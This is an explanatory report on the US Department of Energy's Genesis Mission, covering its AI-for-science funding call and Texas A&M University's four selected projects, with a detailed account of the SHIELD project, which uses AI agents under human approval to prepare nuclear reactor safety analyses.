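# Texas A&amp;M University in the Genesis Mission

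## What the Genesis Mission is and how it funds research

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. Much of the work runs through DOE's 17 national laboratories, including Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California. DOE has also invited research proposals, received more than for any earlier call, and selected almost 300. Universities lead most of these projects, and Texas A&M University (2026) announced in July that its researchers lead four.

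### The executive order and its aim

Trump created the Genesis Mission by signing *Executive Order 14363* on 24 November 2025. In the order, he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy must carry out the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, a former IBM research executive who is now DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

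Much of the order sets deadlines for DOE. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, 90 days to identify the computers it could use, 120 days to pick a first set of data and models, and 240 days to review which laboratories had robots that an AI system could direct. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of a shared AI platform on at least one of the challenges. The order provides no money, so everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates. This matters to researchers who hope to continue past their first nine months.

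The programme's best-known aim, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", does not appear in the order. It comes from a DOE press release, which the science policy reporter Lindsay McKenzie quoted at the time. The aim is best read as an ambition, because it is unclear how anyone would establish that it had been met. DOE must report to the president every year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but those are counts of output. Showing that productivity had doubled would require a measure of output per dollar or per researcher, and a starting value to compare it with. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil named the creation of frontier models (the most capable class of AI models) tailored to science as one way to grade progress, but building such a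 research tool would not show that research had become twice as productive.

DOE sorts the work into three pillars. "Energy dominance" covers fusion power, nuclear reactors and the electricity grid. "Discovery science" ranges from particle physics and cosmology to quantum algorithms. "National security" includes advanced manufacturing, materials for defence, and the supply of critical minerals, meaning those a government judges essential to its economy or security and at risk of supply disruption.

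DOE has set 26 national science and technology challenges under the pillars, more than the 20 the order required. Some have numerical targets. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of DOE briefing slides, lists the goals of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, improving the grid's cost and reliability by up to 10 percent, and cutting the development of new materials from decades to months. Other challenges are more like specific tasks, such as digitising eight decades of nuclear research into a searchable database.

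The list grew to 33 in the summer of 2026, when other departments added subjects such as biomedical research and space exploration. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies are taking part, while *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, puts the number at 20. The funding call that brought in the universities came before this expansion and draws on the original 26.

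### The Platform, and how much of it works

The order mainly calls for a shared system of computing, data and AI, officially named the American Science and Security Platform but more often called the Genesis Mission Platform. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge explained the need for it in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, saying that the supercomputers, datasets and AI models a scientist might want are often at different laboratories.

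The American Science Cloud is the part that users would encounter first. In slides for a July exhibition, the Department of Energy (2026) described it as an environment that connects computers, storage and instruments, with laboratories contributing their own tools. It is not a new data centre. Researchers could search a catalogue for datasets and models, adapt a model to a new subject, train one from scratch or run a simulation, using a common system for login and access rights. Oak Ridge leads this work.

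The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, writes reusable software components for preparing data, testing models and coordinating AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as simulation codes. Scientists working on the challenges then adapt these components to their own subjects. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that DOE had awarded Argonne $30 million for ModCon. This was part of $320 million in awards that month. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported that the awards were to begin building the Platform.

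The Platform relies on the laboratories' supercomputers for computing power. Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley were already in place. DOE is adding Lux in partnership with the chip maker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. Oak Ridge leases Lux rather than buying it, and supplies the building, power, cooling and data, an arrangement that is new for a laboratory. Oak Ridge's target for having Lux in operation was July 2026.

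Companies also supply commercial AI models and software. The Department of Energy's list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Google has pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to meter model usage.

By late 2026 the platform was partly in use but unfinished. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that Gil had promised a "minimum viable product" within the year. In August GovCIO reported the launch of the American Science Cloud, with access for the 342 organisations in the first round of research projects. But that summer the cloud's website, the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, still described what the system would do "once deployed" and said that science teams were trying early prototypes. Cindy Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray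 facility at Berkeley, reports that researchers there have been using the platform in their work. The programme's main page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), revised on 18 September 2026, says the mission "is building" its platform. That autumn the selected teams could probably expect a set of early services running on supercomputers that already had many other users.

Access to the Platform also does not guarantee time on a supercomputer. In *The Genesis Mission* (2026), its slides for a webinar in March, the Department of Energy warned applicants that it would allocate computing time through a separate process after making the awards, and that it expected demand to exceed supply.

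### The Consortium is a separate matter

On 6 February 2026 DOE also announced a Genesis Mission Consortium, a public-private membership body separate from ModCon. Members offer computing power, AI tokens or expertise, and meet in working groups on AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. At a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, Gil put participants' contributions at more than $800 million, some of it probably in kind, and opened the Consortium to universities.

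Consortium membership does not affect who gets research money. The Department of Energy told applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) that they did not have to belong to the Consortium, and that winning an award would not make them members. The Consortium ran a service to help institutions find partners, but non-members could use it too. A university that has "joined the Genesis Mission" may therefore have won a research award, become a Consortium member, or both.

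### The rules of the funding call

DOE chose its research teams through a request for applications (RFA), DE-FOA-0003612, published on 17 March 2026. Six of its offices took part, including the Office of Science, the Office of Nuclear Energy and the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. DOE expected to spend $293.76 million from the current and earlier years' budgets, according to the RFA, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, is pursuing the security-focused challenges separately.

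The RFA has 21 topics. Seventeen come from the list of 26 challenges, and the other four concern needs that cut across the Platform, such as modernising old simulation codes and protecting AI workflows from cyberattack. Each topic is divided into focus areas. There were 99 at the start, and DOE dropped one in April. Focus areas are fairly narrow; under advanced manufacturing, for instance, AI agents for making chemicals are one and AI for processing materials is another. A Phase I application, the smaller of the two kinds, had to address exactly one focus area.

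DOE also limited each institution to leading one application per focus area, but let institutions join any number of teams in a supporting role. A large university could therefore lead several projects, each in a different focus area. DOE generally treats the campuses of a state university system as separate institutions if they have registered separately with the federal government.

US universities, national laboratories, companies and non-profit organisations could lead a team, while foreign institutions and other federal agencies could take part only as members. Every application named a single principal investigator, who leads the project and answers to DOE for it. The investigator had to hold a permanent or indefinitely extendable post at the lead institution and could lead only one application, but could serve on any number of others. DOE did not require US citizenship or previous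 DOE funding.

Nobody could apply alone. For the purposes of the RFA, partners fall into three categories:

- national laboratories and scientific user facilities, which are shared installations such as particle accelerators that outside researchers apply to use
- companies
- universities, non-profits and others

A Phase I team, including its leader, had to span at least two of these. A university could qualify by teaming with a national laboratory or a company, but not with only another university. A partner that received no DOE money still counted if the proposal spelled out its intellectual contribution. DOE expected a team's companies to receive up to 20 percent of the requested budget in total, and it required each funded company to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of its own research.

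The reviewers' criteria were, in descending order of importance, scientific or technical merit and impact, the feasibility of the methods, the team and its resources, and the budget.

### From nine months to three years

A Phase I project lasts nine months and costs between $500,000 and $750,000, including overheads. This covers the whole team, so the lead institution may keep only part of it. The team has to design a research workflow that uses AI, demonstrate it, and measure whether the AI brings a large enough advantage to justify more money. DOE wants this measurement to help it decide what to fund next, and is not really asking for discoveries in nine months, which is short for most kinds of science.

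Phase II is the larger award, for a bigger team over three years. DOE describes it as three to five times the Phase I level of effort per year, which is easy to misread as three to five times the Phase I award. The estimate works like this:

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I award for nine months | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Same rate of spending over a full year (× 12/9) | about $667,000 | $1 million |
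| Phase II per year (× 3 at the low end, × 5 at the high end) | $2 million | $5 million |
| Phase II over three years (× 3) | $6 million | $15 million |

The Department of Energy (DOE) left the multiplication by three or five out of its published answer, so $500,000 × 12/9 appears to equal $2 million, but the totals are right. A Phase II award is 12 to 20 times the size of the Phase I award it builds on. This range is a guide, and DOE may go outside it.

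Team requirements are also stricter in Phase II. A team must include a company and either a national laboratory or a user facility, while a university becomes "strongly encouraged but not required". A university whose only Phase I partner was a laboratory would have to add a company to continue to Phase II.

A go/no-go review takes place between the two phases, no earlier than six months after a project starts. A team can ask for up to three more months if, for example, an experiment is running late. Passing the review makes a team eligible for Phase II but does not guarantee funding, because the Department of Energy (DOE) may not have money for the team's focus area. DOE told applicants it would pick "only a small fraction" of the Phase I teams for Phase II. The other teams' projects end. DOE allows Phase I teams to merge, drop members or add outsiders for Phase II.

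Funding 250 teams in Phase II at the lowest estimate of $6 million each would cost $1.5 billion, about five times the budget of the entire call.

Phase I teams also have little time to work before Phase II proposals are due. In the RFA, DOE set a deadline of 17 December 2026 for Phase II proposals that build on 2026 Phase I awards. It told applicants to budget for a 1 July start, which would have given them five and a half months before the deadline. But DOE did not announce its selections until 22 July, which leaves less than five months. DOE noted in its webinar slides that the December date may change, depending on when awards start.

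Teams that thought they had already met the goals of Phase I could skip it and apply directly for Phase II. That option was closed in 2026 for 12 focus areas, including two under critical minerals. Phase I teams in those areas still get their go/no-go review, but by April DOE had not decided whether to open those areas for Phase II in 2027.

### What DOE selected

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced 278 selected projects on 22 July 2026 in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them (60 percent), national laboratories lead 87, companies lead 19 and non-profits lead 4.

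The projects involve 342 institutions: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 non-profits and 14 others. Companies are the largest group but lead about 7 percent of the projects. This is roughly what one would expect from rules that reward teams for having an industrial partner but limit industry's share of the budget.

The money is spread unevenly across projects. One nuclear energy project has $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total according to AIP. That is four times the maximum in DOE's Phase II range.

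The 278 selections were invitations to negotiate as of 22 July, although DOE's announcement and most press coverage called them "awards". DOE wrote in the announcement that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". Each team must negotiate terms before it can receive an award, and DOE can withdraw a selection for any reason during negotiations.

A second batch came on 8 October, with 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more in Phase I. The Phase II projects average $13.25 million, near the top of the estimated range. None of them can have started as Phase I projects selected in July, because those would not have reached their six-month review by then. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297 projects, although the 278 in the first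 batch and 18 in the second add up to 296.

### The dispute over money

The main criticism of the programme in 2026 has been about its funding. Critics argue that the administration cannot promise to double scientific productivity while cutting the agencies that pay for science. Some reports have also accused DOE of taking money from existing research to pay for Genesis.

Both complaints have some support. Most of the money for the Platform awards and the RFA comes out of DOE's regular annual appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The main exception is the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million more for the National Nuclear Security Administration. In his budget for fiscal year 2027, Trump did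 not directly request money for Genesis, and he proposed cuts to the Office of Science. According to AIP, these include 20 percent from basic energy sciences and 9 percent each from high energy physics and nuclear physics, mostly from research. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science, has urged Congress to reject a proposed cut of $890 million and instead add $420 million for research.

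Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, made the point more broadly in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He sees Genesis as one part of a federal research portfolio, not a substitute for the other science agencies' work.

In an interview with Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was moving research funds to Genesis. He is closer to his critics on the size of the budget. In June, he said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that for the programme to last, Congress would have to appropriate more money for research and development and pass a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent.

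The denial and the Institute for Progress's accounting can both be true. Genesis draws on ordinary DOE research money, but this does not show that any particular grant was lost because of it, and DOE may well have spent the same funds on similar work under another name. However, because Genesis has so little money of its own, it competes with everything else in the same budget, and that competition gets worse if the budget shrinks.

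Any Phase II awards to the teams now in Phase I would depend on appropriations that Congress has yet to settle. In mid-November, the House and Senate still disagreed on science spending for fiscal year 2027, which had begun on 1 October. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, gave 11 December as the deadline for a funding deal, six days before the date set in the RFA for Phase II proposals.

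## What Texas A&amp;M joined, and on what terms

Texas A&M University announced on 27 July 2026 that it had "joined" the Genesis Mission. Five days earlier, DOE had selected four proposals led by the university's researchers for Phase I, the programme's nine-month stage, and invited the teams to negotiate terms separately. "Joined" is a loose word for this, since each project has its own leader, partners and agreement with DOE.

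Institutions can also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, which is separate from the research awards. Texas A&M does not mention the Consortium in its announcement. The university may have joined, but its four projects do not depend on membership.

President Susan Ballabina said the selection showed the calibre of the university's research, while Angela Wilson, the vice president for research, stressed the access to data, computing power and expertise. The Department of Energy has promised award holders use of the Genesis Mission Platform, including commercial AI models and software for running AI agents. In return, the department may add award holders' successful models and workflows to the American Science Cloud, where other researchers could use them. The university's announcement does not include award amounts or start dates.

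### The four projects

Two of the projects concern critical minerals, one nuclear reactors and one physics experiments. Two of the leaders, Yang Liu and Kung-Hui Chu, are professors at the university but lead their projects through the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES), its engineering research agency.

| Project | Leader and department | Lead institution | Focus area | Main partners | DOE funding office |
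|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD: AI for reactor safety analysis and licensing | Yang Liu, nuclear engineering | TEES | Not stated | Argonne National Laboratory, Oklo, Westinghouse | Not stated |
| Scalable Agentic Digital Twins for Autonomous Precision Facilities | Jonas Karthein, physics and astronomy | Texas A&M University | AI-driven Accelerator Facilities | Argonne, MIT, Michigan State University, Gravistar USA | Not stated |
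| Multimodal AI Finders for REE (rare earth element) Deposits | Nicholas Perez, geology and geophysics | Texas A&M University | Geological Finders/Keepers | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Not stated |
| AIM-BioCM: a map for biomining of critical minerals | Kung-Hui Chu, civil and environmental engineering | TEES | Geological Finders/Keepers | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US Geological Survey, Emory University, Montana State University, University of Montana | Biological and Environmental Research |

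The table has gaps because the Department of Energy's official *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) gives only titles, leaders, institutions and addresses. The focus areas for Karthein and Perez come from an article by Texas A&M's College of Arts and Sciences, which also names their partners. Michigan State takes part through its Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB), which lists the project among its collaborations. The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science names Liu's industrial partners in *Data science lab receives Genesis Mission grant award from Department of Energy* (2026).

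Of the four projects, only Chu's has a confirmed funding office. An August flyer from the Department of Energy lists all 58 projects supported by its Biological and Environmental Research programme, including Chu's and seven others in the same focus area. Perez's is not listed, so another office presumably funds it. Basic Energy Sciences, another programme in the department's Office of Science, is a plausible candidate because it co-funds two of those eight projects.

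A Phase II team must include a company. Liu's team has two, both established nuclear firms, and Karthein's has Gravistar, a Californian start-up that takes part without DOE money. Neither minerals project has a named company among its partners, so Chu and Perez would probably each have to recruit one before applying for Phase II.

### How two projects won in one focus area

DOE let each institution lead only one application per focus area. Yet Chu and Perez both won in Geological Finders/Keepers, where the selected projects range from mapping deposits to extracting minerals in place.

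DOE probably treats TEES and the university as separate applicants. Its July list places Chu and Liu at TEES and Karthein and Perez at Texas A&M University, with different postal codes. Under DOE rules, an institution with its own federal registration is generally a separate applicant. TEES also wins federal money in its own name. HigherGov's *DENE0009493* (2024), an entry in a database of federal grants, records an $800,000 award to TEES from DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy in August 2024.

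This is an inference, because DOE gave its rule in answer to a question about the campuses of a state university system, and TEES is a research agency, not a campus. But it seems much less likely that DOE missed or waived a breach of its own limit.

The separation is mostly administrative. Perez's team, which applied through the university, includes researchers from the petroleum, mechanical and ocean engineering departments. The separation was still useful because, with a single registration, the university would have had to choose between Chu's and Perez's proposals before submitting either.

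The two teams are competing in a focus area where DOE has selected at least nine projects, including Perez's. Few Phase I teams will reach Phase II. Chu and Perez could in principle merge their teams and apply together.

### What the awards are worth

Phase I awards are $500,000 to $750,000 per team, so the university's four total $2 million to $3 million, or about 0.7 to 1 percent of the $293.76 million that DOE expected to spend under the call. The university leads about 1.4 percent of the Phase I projects, which make up all but one of the 278 projects selected in July. Its share of the money is smaller because the larger Phase II awards take up much of the total.

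A closer estimate is difficult. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, DOE gave no total dollar amount when it announced the selections, and its list has no figures for individual projects. For one project, Karthein predicts that wide use of his team's system could recover more than $15 million a year in experimental time, which he puts at roughly 20 times the initial investment. That implies an investment of about $750,000, the maximum for Phase I. His prediction may be wrong, but he presumably knows how much his team requested.

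The university will share this money with other institutions. In most cases, DOE intends to make one award to the lead institution, which then pays its partners through subawards. Chu's team has six institutions, so an even split of the maximum award would give each $125,000, including overheads. That might pay for one researcher and some laboratory costs over nine months. The lead probably takes more than an even share.

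National laboratories are an exception to this arrangement. After selecting a project, DOE asks the lead institution for a revised budget that excludes any laboratory or other federal agency, which implies that DOE pays them separately. All four teams include a laboratory, and Chu's also includes the US Geological Survey, a federal agency. The agreements the university and TEES sign may therefore total less than the headline range.

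DOE is making the agreements under its "other transaction" authority, which lets an agency negotiate terms outside the standard federal grant rules. It can reimburse a team's costs, much as a grant would, or pay when the team reaches agreed milestones. Milestone payments would put more of the risk on the university if, say, an experiment ran late. Each team must supply a plan for managing and sharing its data before DOE makes a Phase I award.

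### The Florida State project and other partner roles

Texas A&M researchers also work on projects that other institutions lead. Grigory Rogachev, who heads the university's physics and astronomy department, is a co-principal investigator on "Quantum-Enhanced Evaluation of Nuclear Reaction Cross Sections in R-Matrix Theory". Alexander Volya of Florida State University leads the project, which is one of Florida State's four Genesis projects (Florida State University, 2026). Co-principal investigator is a courtesy title here, because the call classes everyone but a project's leader as senior or key personnel.

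The project aims to extract the properties of nuclei from reaction measurements. When a particle strikes a nucleus, the cross section measures how likely a given reaction is at a given energy. A plot of cross section against energy often has sharp peaks, called resonances, at energies where the particle and the nucleus briefly combine.

Physicists use R-matrix theory to work back from these peaks to the nucleus that produced them. They draw an imaginary boundary around the colliding particles. Outside it, the nuclear force is negligible and the equations have known solutions. Inside it, an exact calculation is usually too hard, so they replace the full problem with a set of energy levels, each with an energy E_λ and a strength γ_λ. In the simplest case, where the particles can only bounce off each other, the quantity that joins the two regions is

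R(E) = Σ γ_λ² / (E_λ − E)

where E is the energy of the collision and the sum runs over all the levels. When E comes close to one of the E_λ, that level's term becomes very large, and this can produce a resonance. An analyst adjusts the energies and strengths until the calculated cross sections match the measured ones.

The fitting can be slow because levels overlap, reactions have several possible outcomes, and quite different sets of values may fit the same data about equally well. The team wants AI tools to find the values automatically and estimate their uncertainty. If this succeeds, the results should depend less on the choices of whoever does the fit.

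The quantum computing part is more speculative. The number of possible arrangements of protons and neutrons in a nucleus grows so fast as particles are added that it soon overwhelms a conventional computer. A quantum computer might represent those arrangements more naturally and with fewer resources because it stores information in quantum states, and the team will investigate whether it does.

Any money Rogachev's group receives from this project is in addition to the $2 million to $3 million for the four projects that Texas A&M leads.

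The university also has an indirect link to Prometheus, the $60 million nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Zaid Abulawi, a doctoral student in nuclear engineering at Texas A&M, supported the project as an intern at the laboratory in the summer of 2026. Texas A&M itself is not a partner in the project. The laboratory names four university partners: North Carolina State, Penn State, Tennessee and UT Austin.

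Texas A&M may have other partner roles. DOE's list names only project leaders, so partners can be identified only where a full team has been published. The August flyer lists full teams for the 58 projects of one DOE programme, and Texas A&M appears only as the leader of Chu's project. Among the other 220 July selections, Florida State's project is the only one in which Texas A&M is a confirmed partner.

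### How Texas A&M compares with other universities

Texas A&M leads four projects on DOE's July list. Only MIT (six), Stanford and Wisconsin–Madison (five each) lead more, and Arizona, Duke, Florida State and Iowa State also lead four. EnergyCapital HTX's *4 Houston researchers awarded projects in DOE's Genesis Mission* counts twelve projects based in Texas, so Texas A&M leads a third of them. The total of four includes TEES's projects, which is fair as a measure of the university's research, though DOE lists two under Texas A&M and two under TEES.

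According to Irving (2026), in *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*, DOE received more than 5,000 applications, which would mean it selected fewer than 6 percent of them. Texas A&M's four wins are more impressive if it submitted only a few proposals, but the university's announcement does not give that number.

Texas A&M compares less well on partner roles:

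| University | Projects led | Partner roles |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 6 | 9 |
| Texas A&M, with TEES | 4 | At least 1 |
| Penn State | 3 | At least 3 |
| UT Austin | 2 | At least 4 |
| Georgia Tech | 2 | At least 6 |

MIT reported its own figures, and one of its nine partner roles is in Karthein's project. Penn State reports a part in Prometheus, but DOE's August flyer lists it on two more teams. UT Austin reports three partner roles and Georgia Tech (2026) reports five, but the flyer lists each on one more project. Universities evidently overlook or omit some of their partner roles, and Texas A&M may have done the same.

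Counting projects also hides differences in size. UT Austin leads half as many projects as Texas A&M, but it has eight researchers on Prometheus, the largest project, which has $60 million over three years. Texas A&M's four teams together can receive at most $3 million in Phase I, one twentieth of that amount. UT Austin has not published its share of the Prometheus funding. Texas A&M is strong in the number of small projects it leads, but it has no known part in Prometheus.

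### Where the awards stand in December 2026

Selection does not guarantee funding, and some universities have explained this more clearly than others. MIT wrote that its funding was pending until negotiations finished, and Georgia Tech added a similar note at the end of its article. The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science called Liu's selection a "grant award" in its headline on 5 August. That same month, DOE still described Chu's project as selected for negotiation.

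The university's articles from July and August give no signing date for any of the four agreements. The College of Arts and Sciences wrote that Karthein's team would spend "the next nine months" on its project, which would mean finishing in April 2027 if work began at once. The team may have started, but this plan doesn't show that the award was signed. The four projects have been selected, and their funding is likely but unconfirmed.

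DOE has made further selections since July. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), updated on 8 October, includes a catalysis project at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, that was not on the July list. The Brookhaven list has no project led by Texas A&M, but it covers only projects involving Brookhaven, so it is weak evidence about the other selections made since July.

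A team's go/no-go review can come no earlier than six months after the start date. The first row below uses the start date DOE gave applicants for their budgets, and the last two rows are illustrations.

| Project starts | Earliest review | Nine months end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| 22 July 2026, the day of the announcement | 22 January 2027 | 21 April 2027 |
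| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 31 August 2027 |

All of these reviews would come after the Department of Energy's 17 December 2026 deadline for Phase II proposals. The department's entry on Grants.gov, the federal website for funding calls, still listed that date in late August.

The late announcement worsened an existing problem, because even a project that started on 1 July would have reached its review two weeks after the deadline. DOE may have intended teams to submit proposals first and have their eligibility settled later, or it may have set the deadline without checking when reviews would take place.

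Missing the deadline would probably not exclude the Texas A&M teams. The call stays open after 17 December, although DOE may decline late proposals without reviewing them. DOE has also said it expects Phase I teams to move into Phase II during fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September. The simplest solution would be for DOE to move the date, as it warned in March it might.

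## Preparing reactor safety analyses with AI: the SHIELD project

Yang Liu's project, SHIELD, aims to shorten the work of preparing the safety analyses a company needs before it can build and run a nuclear reactor. The "SHI" stands for Secure Human-in-the-loop Intelligence, meaning that a person approves the AI's work at set points. Liu directs the Generative AI for Science and Engineering (GAISE) Lab at the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science. Shuiwang Ji, a computer science professor who co-directs the lab, is SHIELD's co-principal investigator.

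### What a safety analysis is and how it reaches the regulator

A safety analysis uses calculations to show that a reactor will stay within safe limits during normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Engineers might ask how hot the fuel gets if a coolant pump stops. They answer many such questions with a system code, a program that models the reactor as a network of pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and core channels and calculates how mass, momentum and energy move through it.

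For coolant flowing steadily through a heated channel, the energy part of the calculation comes down to

ΔT = Q / (ṁ c)

where ΔT is the rise in coolant temperature along the channel, Q is the heat added per second, ṁ is the mass of coolant passing per second and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree. If the flow halves and the power stays the same, the temperature rise doubles. In practice the power usually changes too, because hotter fuel tends to slow the chain reaction, so the code has to follow both from moment to moment.

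Engineers repeat this for a long list of possible accidents. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) says the work covers earthquakes, tsunamis and fires, and is labour-intensive enough to delay licensing significantly.

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. One route is a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The safety analysis goes into the final safety analysis report. According to the NRC's evaluation of a report from the reactor company Oklo, the final safety analysis report must also contain the principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements that the design has to meet.

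NRC staff then question the applicant, often through formal requests for additional information. Each round typically takes 60 to 90 days, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories. The study reports that NuScale answered more than 4,000 such questions about its small light-water reactor and spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour getting the design certified.

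DOE can authorise some test and pilot reactors itself. For these, the developer submits to DOE a documented safety analysis that covers many of the same topics: normal operation, faults and accidents.

The manual work starts well before an analysis reaches a regulator. A system code reads an input file that lists every pipe length, material property, starting temperature and solver setting. Engineers find these values in drawings, spreadsheets and old reports, fill gaps with their own judgement, and type everything into the format the code requires. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Liu's group and Argonne, estimates that this can take days to weeks for one model of a complex system. After the run, engineers copy results into other programs and the licensing documents, and check that they all agree. A mistake in the input file can make a safety margin look larger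 than it is.

### One analysis, from references to approval

SHIELD would connect these steps in a single workflow. The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science has published only a short description of the project, without naming the simulation codes. Similar systems show how most of the steps could work, though SHIELD may do some of them differently.

If an engineer asked how a sodium-cooled core responds when the incoming coolant gets hotter, SHIELD would first retrieve the relevant technical references. Such systems usually represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, then find the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. AutoSAM does this and lists the pages it used so the engineer can look them up.

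The agent then writes the input file, starts the simulation and deals with any errors. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) describes this kind of repair for MOOSE, a widely used family of simulation software. The task was to model the bowing of the hexagonal metal ducts that hold fuel in a sodium-cooled reactor. The agent read the instructions, looked for examples in existing models and drafted an input file. A checking tool found invalid solver settings and a section with the wrong name. The agent needed two rounds of edits and three checks to produce a clean file, and the model reproduced the expected bowing pattern.

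A simulation can run without errors and still model the wrong reactor, so SHIELD is supposed to log every action. Reviewers could then trace a number in the final report to the run that produced it and the document that supplied the inputs. SHIELD also assembles the results into a report for review, and engineers approve every "consequential" step.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) suggests which steps might count as consequential in a related kind of engineering. Its workflow pauses at four points, including when the user has left out an input and before the agents commit to a method of analysis, but not for routine calculations. A reactor analysis would probably also benefit from an approval after the run, when an engineer can see whether the results make physical sense.

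These controls are also close to what the Department of Energy (DOE) requested. In its focus area on nuclear plant design and licensing, DOE called for tools that speed up both "under human authority". It also told all nuclear applicants to maintain traceability, human oversight and configuration control (a record of exactly which version of everything they used). SHIELD's focus area is unconfirmed, but the one on design and licensing is the closest match.

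### Why the AI runs on a company's own computers

Reactor designs contain trade secrets and sometimes export-controlled information, so companies are wary of sending them to an outside AI service. Abulawi and colleagues warn that the operators of public chatbots may keep users' prompts and documents or use them to improve their models. Ji leads the part of SHIELD that deals with this problem. His team is adapting open-source AI models that companies can run on their own systems, so they don't have to send design documents or questions about them to anyone else.

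General-purpose AI models need adapting because their training data contains little about specialised nuclear software. Some of the codes are closed-source, so few examples of their input files appear in the public text that companies use to train models. Without adaptation, a model may produce commands that look right but don't exist. Developers can train the model further on suitable examples or, as in AutoSAM, give it access to the manuals while it works.

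A company that hosts its own model can also keep the same version throughout a licensing project, which makes it easier to repeat an analysis later. But it needs suitable computers and cannot use the best commercial models unless their owners allow them to run on its premises. Abulawi and colleagues also consider a secured connection to an outside model acceptable. SHIELD's approach is stricter, which seems sensible for a project with two reactor companies that may not want to share a system.

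### What Liu's group had already built

AutoSAM, published in March 2026, is the best evidence of what the team can do. It writes input files for the System Analysis Module (SAM), a system code that Argonne developed for advanced reactors not cooled by water. The NRC uses SAM in its licensing work.

A single AI agent alternates between reasoning about the task and calling one of seven tools. Two read spreadsheets and text files, two search PDFs and images, two supply instructions for writing and checking a SAM file, and one runs Python code. The PDF tool uses one AI model to transcribe the text, tables and equations on each page and another to describe the figures.

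The agent first writes a human-readable intermediate file that lists the values it found in the documents and where it found them. An engineer can correct this list before the agent turns it into a SAM input file.

The team tried AutoSAM on four cases:

| Case | What the agent received | What it had to model |
|---|---|---|
| Single pipe | A spreadsheet with 30 values | Liquid sodium flowing through a one-metre pipe without heating |
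| Fuel channel | A spreadsheet with 49 values | Coolant entering 100 degrees hotter over 10 seconds, with hotter fuel slowing the chain reaction |
| Advanced Burner Test Reactor core | A diagram and a PDF | Sodium dividing among five channels that add 250 megawatts of heat |
| Molten Salt Reactor Experiment loop | A diagram, a PDF and extra data from the user | Molten salt circulating through a core, a pump and a heat exchanger |

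All four models ran and behaved as expected. In the unheated pipe, for example, the sodium left at the same temperature it entered. The agent used all 79 spreadsheet values in the first two cases. In the other two, it found 45 of the 51 items it needed from the PDFs (88 percent) and all 37 from the images.

These results are promising, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because checking for the right general behaviour would not catch a moderate temperature error. The percentages measure how much information the agent picked up, and Abulawi and colleagues say they did not intend these figures as a formal assessment of quality. They also did not compare AutoSAM with human analysts, so the paper has no figure for time saved.

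In the published tests, users still ran the simulations, reported errors to the agent and analysed the data themselves, which are tasks SHIELD is supposed to automate. The group has since been automating them and has built an error-resolution tool with a database of known errors.

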